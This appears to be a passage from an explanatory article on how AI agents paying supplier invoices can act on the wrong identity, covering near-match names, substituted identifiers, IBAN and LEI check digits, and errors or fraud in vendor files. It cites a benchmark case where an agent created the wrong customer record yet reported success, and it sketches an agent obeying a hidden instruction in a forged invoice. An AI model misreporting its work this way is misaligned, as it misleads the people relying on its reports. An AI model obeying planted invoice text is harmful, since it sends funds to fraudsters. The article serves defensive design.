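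But near-matches carry the same risk as the names that banks return after a close match, because an agent can copy one and search again. If a forged invoice comes from "Müller Handel GmbH", which isn't on file, an agent that is following a hidden instruction, or just trying to finish the task, can submit the suggested "Mueller GmbH" instead. The fraudster then gets the money if the payment program takes the account number from the invoice. If the program takes it from the vendor file, the real supplier gets 4,800 euros it isn't owed, which is much easier to put right.

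The instruction to ask the user doesn't prevent this, because the model may not follow it. The software can instead show the near-matches to the employee and give the agent only the outcome. It can also keep the original name with the invoice, so that a second attempt under another name counts as a correction that somebody has to approve. If an agent needs to see suggestions, for instance to fix a contact's name in a draft email, a mistake does less harm and the company can show them more freely.

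### What identifiers leave unsolved

Requiring a supplier number in every request would remove the spelling problem, but when an employee writes "pay Müller GmbH", a person or program would still have to work out that "Müller GmbH" means supplier 10482. An agent can get this step wrong. In another of Yu and colleagues' tasks, the instruction named two people and then referred to one of them as "the former". GPT-5.4 searched the user directory for a person called "Former Former", found nobody, and abandoned the task.

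One company or customer may also have several identifiers. Ahmed's examples include a customer's billing account numbers, service identifiers and contract numbers, which aren't interchangeable in a query. He recommends a central table that maps these identifiers to one another, because a model can't reliably choose the one a given database requires.

A model can also replace one valid identifier with another. In *When AI Acts on the Wrong Identity*, a post on the website of the software company Splunk, Hogkinson points out that an invented identifier usually causes an error, while a substituted one doesn't. If an agent isolates the wrong computer after a virus alert, the log shows a successful response and the infected machine stays online. Hogkinson gives no figures for how often this happens, and Splunk sells software for the kind of fixed workflow he recommends, but simple arithmetic shows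 how an error can produce another valid identifier. If a company gives 5,000 suppliers random four-digit numbers, a number with a wrong digit belongs to another supplier about half the time. With random ten-digit numbers, this would happen in about one in two million errors.

Longer numbers don't help if the agent copies the complete number of the wrong supplier. It is safer not to let the model write the number. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), a tool call can contain a reference to an earlier result, such as the identifier of the first event in a list, and the program that runs the call fills in the value. The model then can't mistype the identifier, though it can still refer to the wrong entry. Nandi and colleagues go further. Once the customer has confirmed a payment, their code fixes its identifier outside the model's arguments and returns "not found" for a lookup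 of any other payment.

By contrast, the client-update action in Sohail and Haider's system accepts either a search term or an identifier. If several clients match a search term, the search returns a list of candidates. If an agent supplies the wrong identifier directly, it skips this safeguard, and a person would have to notice the error when asked to confirm.

### Check digits and the Legal Entity Identifier

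Check digits can catch a mistyped identifier, but not a valid identifier taken from the wrong record. An IBAN has two check digits. To test an IBAN, a program moves its first four characters to the end, replaces each letter with a number (A is 10, B is 11 and so on), and divides the resulting number by 97. The remainder must be 1.

Mistyping one digit changes *N* by *d* × 10^*k*, where *d* is between 1 and 9. Since 97 is prime and divides neither *d* nor a power of ten, the remainder always changes and the program detects the error. Swapping two neighbouring digits changes *N* by 9*d* × 10^*k*, which 97 doesn't divide either. An invented number passes only about once in 97 attempts.

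But the account numbers of Mueller GmbH, Müller Holding GmbH and the fraudster all leave a remainder of 1, because real banks issued them. The test shows that a number is well formed but not who holds the account.

The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), the worldwide code that some banks accept in place of a payee's name, has 20 characters, the last two of which are check digits of the same kind. Anyone can look up a code for free and find the organisation's official name, its address and usually its number in a national register. The entry may also name its parent companies, which is what distinguishes Mueller GmbH from Müller Holding GmbH.

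The LEI's main weakness is coverage. Roughly three million organisations have one, while the British company register alone lists more than five million companies. Most holders got one because financial regulators require it to trade securities or derivatives, so a bank or investment fund will have a code but a small printing firm probably won't. Holders also have to renew the entry every year for a fee, and many don't. A lapsed code still refers to the same organisation, but nobody has recently confirmed the name and address recorded under it.

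An LEI entry doesn't include a bank account. The codes are public, so a fraudster can copy the supplier's LEI onto a forged invoice as easily as its name or tax number.

### Errors in the trusted record

Everything so far assumes that entry 10482 is correct. Vendor files often contain duplicates, for example because two offices each added the same supplier. If Mueller GmbH also has the number 12077, the search returns several matches although there is only one firm. The employee may choose either entry, and the payment may well arrive. But if the company pays the same invoice again under the other entry, software that detects double payments by comparing supplier and invoice numbers will miss it. When the company merges the two entries, it should keep 12077 as a pointer to 10482 so that older orders still lead to the right record.

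Agents can also add errors to the records. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) describes an agent that had to enter a company, Arcturus Digital, as a customer in an accounting program. It instead created an individual customer called Elena Vasquez, with the company's name only in a secondary field, and noted that it had succeeded. It then attached two invoices, a payment and a journal entry to her record. A later check against that record would find her but give no sign that the customer should have been a company.

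Entries also go out of date. If the supplier has changed banks and nobody has updated the file, a genuine invoice won't match the stored account, and the payment will stop until somebody phones to check. A better method of comparing the numbers wouldn't have prevented this false alarm. An entry can also change between approval and payment, so the software should record which version the employee approved and ask again if the account number has changed since then.

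Fraud does the most damage here because the resolve-once sequence relies heavily on the stored values. Suppose a fraudster persuades a clerk to replace the account number in entry 10482, then sends an invoice with the new number. The software finds the right supplier by name, confirms that the account on the invoice agrees with the file, and binds to the right entry, so the payment program pays the fraudster. The bank's payee-name check may still catch the fraud, because it compares the name with a record that the clerk couldn't change.

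Using the stored value therefore moves much of the risk from paying invoices to maintaining the vendor file. This is usually safer, because a supplier changes its bank account far less often than it sends an invoice, so the company can confirm each change by telephone. It is no longer safer if the agent that pays invoices can also edit the file, because a single misleading email could then change both the payment and the record used to check it.
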